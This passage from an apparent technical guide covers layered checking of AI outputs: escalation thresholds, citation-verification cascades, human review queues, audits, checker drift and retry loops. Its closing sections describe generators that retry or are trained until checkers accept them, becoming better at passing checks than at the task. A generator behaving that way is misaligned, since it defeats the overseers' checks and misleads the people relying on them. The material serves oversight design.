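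The experiments used models from 2024 and compared their answers rather than checkers' verdicts. Two yes-or-no verdicts agree by chance more often than two answers drawn from many possibilities, so agreement between checkers is weaker evidence. Kolawole and colleagues set their thresholds from about 100 examples. If a panel makes no mistakes on 100 settled cases, its true error rate could still be as high as 3.6%, well above the 1% of released outputs that are wrong in the worked pair.

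### Escalating only the doubtful cases

A system can also use one model's uncertainty to choose which cases to escalate. In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) sample ten answers from the generator and measure how much they differ in meaning. Their method accepts the original answer if the difference is below a lower threshold and flags it if the difference is above a higher one. Between the two thresholds, the method samples ten answers from a second model and flags the original if the two models' answers differ too much.

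The researchers tested 20 pairs of models, mostly older Llama and Mixtral ones, on three sets of factual questions. With Llama 3 70B as the second model, the largest gain in AUROC over the generator's own consistency was between 0.07 and 0.10. Keeping 95% of that gain required consulting the second model on 72% to 86.5% of questions, and keeping 70% required consulting it on 40% to 49%. The researchers conclude that a small number of calls brings most of the improvement, but in these figures the gain grows only somewhat faster than the number of calls.

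One likely reason is that the method accepts consistent answers without checking them against a second model, although Hamidieh and colleagues found that a second model helps most with such answers.

When the second model was weaker than the generator, calling it more often improved results at first and then made them worse. The method also needs labelled data to set its thresholds. Xue and colleagues used 400 questions per dataset, and the thresholds worked nearly as well on new questions.

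### A database lookup before a language model

Kim and colleagues built a cascade that starts with a rule-based program, bibtex-updater, which looks up each citation in databases and marks it as verified, hallucinated or uncertain. A language model then judges only the uncertain citations and can make up to five lookups of its own.

On HALLMARK's main test set, the program settled 882 of 1,119 citations and sent the other 237 to a language model. Depending on the language model, the cascade caught 97.4% to 99.0% of wrong citations and flagged 3.7% to 3.9% of correct ones. Language models that had lookup tools and judged every citation flagged 43% to 48% of the correct ones. On a second test set, the cascade flagged 5.5% to 5.8% of correct citations.

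Those models tended to flag a citation when one database had no record of it, although real papers are often missing from a database. In a separate test of this rule on three databases, flagging a citation if any of them lacked it produced false alarms on 72.9% of correct citations and caught 83.5% of wrong ones. Requiring all three to lack it reduced these rates to 4.9% and 25.1%. A single missing record is therefore a reason to escalate a citation rather than reject it.

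The researchers treat the cascade's results as an upper bound because they developed the program and the benchmark together. On 341 citations that ChatGPT wrote on 42 topics, the program alone caught 92.9% of the wrong ones and flagged 7.6% of the correct ones. It caught every citation to an invented article but only 3 of the 12 that listed the wrong authors for a real article.

The language model also seems to add little to the cascade. Of the 237 uncertain citations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cleared only 2, flagged 151, and left 84 undecided, which the cascade then flagged. Based on the reported counts, flagging all 237 without any model would have given almost the same result, with about 99% detection and 4% false alarms. GPT-5.1 cleared 11, at least 10 of them wrongly. In a separate run of the program, however, flagging everything it left undecided raised false alarms to 14.0%, so a second stage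 may be more useful when the program confirms fewer real papers.

### Checking work that has many steps

When an AI agent works through a long task, checking every step can cost more than the work itself. In *Sherlock*, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) planted faults in individual steps of such tasks and measured how much worse the final results became. Faults in the last step did the most damage, followed by faults in the first step. Later steps often corrected mistakes made in the middle. Their system therefore prioritizes checking the last step, then the first, then the middle steps that combine the most inputs.

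It also starts the next steps while a check is running, and rolls them back if the check changes the output substantially. This cut running time by up to 48.7% compared with waiting for each check. Most checks left the output unchanged, so there was usually nothing to undo. The method suits drafts and calculations better than actions such as sending an email, which a rollback can't reverse.

### Escalating to people

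If the two models in the worked example sent their disagreements straight to a person, that person would read 460 of every 1,000 outputs, and about nine in ten of those would be correct. If only 2% of outputs were wrong, the person would still read about 456 and find 10 errors among them.

Placing the strong checker between the cheap checkers and the person makes the person's job manageable, because they read only the outputs that the whole pipeline flags, including those that both cheap checkers flagged. The person reads 131 outputs, 90 of them wrong, at a 10% base rate, and 62 outputs, 18 of them wrong, at 2%.

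A growing backlog and less time spent on each review are signs that reviewers have too much to read. Reviewers who rarely find an error may also start dismissing flags without reading them closely. If the queue is too long, reviewers can start with the outputs most likely to be wrong. When the two checkers in the worked example disagree, those are the outputs that only the conservative checker flags.

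Whether to accept a longer queue depends on how much harm missed errors and false alarms do. Kim and colleagues point out that flagging a citation amounts to accusing a named author. ICLR, a machine-learning conference that used an automated citation checker in 2026, reported a significant false-alarm rate.

In some work, correct outputs are the rare ones. A system that searches for proofs of open problems may produce a hundred failures for every success, and people then review what the checkers pass. Nie and colleagues calculate how many passed outputs a person reads, on average, for each correct one. With base rate *b*, detection rate *d* and false-alarm rate *f*, the number is

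1 + *b*(1 − *d*) / [(1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)].

On the Putnam proofs, gpt-oss-120b caught 38.4% of wrong proofs with ordinary voting and 70.4% with a separate check of each suspected error. If 1% of proofs are correct and the checker wrongly flags 5% of those, people would read 65 unflagged proofs for each correct one with voting, and 32 with separate checks. Over all three sets of proofs, separate checks left people 46% fewer wrong proofs to review than voting did. Training the model to judge suspected errors raised the reduction to 57%.

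They also show how to choose a threshold for real use. To be 90% confident that the false alarm rate is below 5%, they allow at most one flag among 100 correct proofs reserved for this purpose. If the true rate were 5%, one flag or none would occur only 3.7% of the time. Two or fewer would occur 11.8% of the time, which exceeds the 10% limit for 90% confidence.

You can use the same calculation to limit how many wrong outputs the cheap checkers release without review. You collect 100 wrong outputs and require the checkers to release at most one. If they pass, you can be 90% confident that they release fewer than 5% of wrong outputs without review. The pair in the worked example releases exactly 5%, so it would usually fail this test.

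### Auditing the cases that nobody escalates

When the checkers agree on a wrong verdict, the case never reaches the stronger checker. Two of the models that Kim and colleagues tested, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B, gave different verdicts on 225 of the 1,119 citations and the same verdict on the other 894. Of those shared verdicts, 274 (31%) were wrong, most of them false alarms. Escalating every disagreement would have left these 274 errors in place, more than the number of citations it sent for review.

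To find these mistakes, a person has to check a random sample of the cases where the panel agrees. Hiding the verdicts from the reviewer is better, since knowing that every checker passed an output could make the reviewer less careful.

The size of the sample depends on what you need to know. About 1% of the worked pair's released outputs are wrong if its mistakes are independent, and about 2% if they are nested. If the rate is 1%, an audit of 300 outputs has a 95% chance of finding at least one error, but you need about 1,000 outputs to reliably tell a 1% rate from a 2% rate.

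An audit also helps estimate how many errors the panel releases. Suppose a panel releases 4,750 of 10,000 outputs, and an audit of 1,000 released outputs finds 10 errors. The panel has released about 48 errors in total, with a 95% interval of roughly 23 to 87. Rejected outputs need a much smaller sample. In the worked pair, 31% of rejected outputs are correct, so an audit of 50 would find about 15 correct ones.

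When you know what causes the shared mistakes, as with the recent papers in HALLMARK, you can ask the checkers to report uncertainty instead. Kim and colleagues told four models in the prompt that their knowledge has a cutoff and asked them to answer "uncertain" about papers that might have been published after it.

| Checker | "Uncertain" on papers from 2024–2025 | "Uncertain" on papers from 2021–2023 |
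|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48.9% | 8.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 94.4% | 52.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 95.3% |

The note worked best with Sonnet, which mostly escalated the recent papers. Its false-alarm rate on the recent papers it still judged fell from 18.6% to 9.7%. Gemini also escalated selectively, but it flagged 47% of the correct recent papers it judged. GPT-5.1 and Qwen3 escalated so many older papers that they would have saved reviewers little work.

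### Noticing when a checker changes

The error rates of two hosted models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, changed between May and September 2026. Kim and colleagues found that Sonnet's detection rate rose from 78.1% to 91.6% and its false-alarm rate from 12.7% to 16.1%. When they replayed the same inputs, Opus gave the same verdict as before on 90% of citations, and Sonnet did so on only 75%.

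The share of outputs escalated is a warning sign you can track without labels. If the aggressive checker's false-alarm rate rose from 45% to 60%, the pair in the worked example would escalate 58% of outputs instead of 46%, and the cost per output would rise to 7.8 units.

Other changes don't affect the share of outputs escalated. If the aggressive checker's detection rate fell from 90% to 70%, the pair would still escalate 46% of outputs. The conservative checker catches half of the errors, so each error that the aggressive checker newly misses is as likely to create a split as to remove one. But the pair would release 15 wrong outputs per 1,000 instead of 5, and the pipeline's detection rate would fall to 80%.

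You therefore need to track each checker's flag rate separately, as well as rerun the labelled outputs and continue the random audits. The audits can also reveal changes in the generator or in the kind of work it receives, which a fixed set of labelled outputs would miss.

### Retrying until the checkers agree

A rejected output often goes back to the generator for another attempt. This gives a wrong answer more chances to get through. In the worked pair, each wrong answer has a 5% chance of passing both checkers. If the generator can't solve a question and writes a different wrong answer each time, the chance that at least one of ten attempts passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. (This assumes that the attempts pass or fail independently.)

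Suppose the generator always solves 900 of 1,000 questions and never solves the other 100. After one attempt at each question, the pair accepts 475 answers, about 1% of which are wrong. If the generator retries up to ten times whenever an answer doesn't pass both checkers, the pair accepts about 940 answers, 4.3% of which are wrong. Retrying doesn't make the checkers worse, but it selects for errors they miss. Training a generator on answers that the same checkers accept could have a similar effect.

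Some errors also survive many rounds of review. Nie and colleagues describe a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for more than 50 years. Human reviewers and 12 rounds of AI review with models from Anthropic and OpenAI had missed a mistake in the proof. Checking each suspected error separately then revealed it. The same method found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints the researchers tried it on, although the main conclusions held after revision. These cases show that a different way of checking can find errors that many rounds of review have missed, but they don't show how often repeated review misses an error.

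It helps to limit the number of attempts, record how many each accepted output took, and audit more heavily the outputs that took many. You can also reserve one checker to run only on accepted outputs. If more outputs pass the regular checkers but the separate checker and the audits find just as many errors among them, the generator is probably getting better at passing the checks and not at the task. The separate checker is useful for this only if nobody uses its verdicts to send outputs back for revision.
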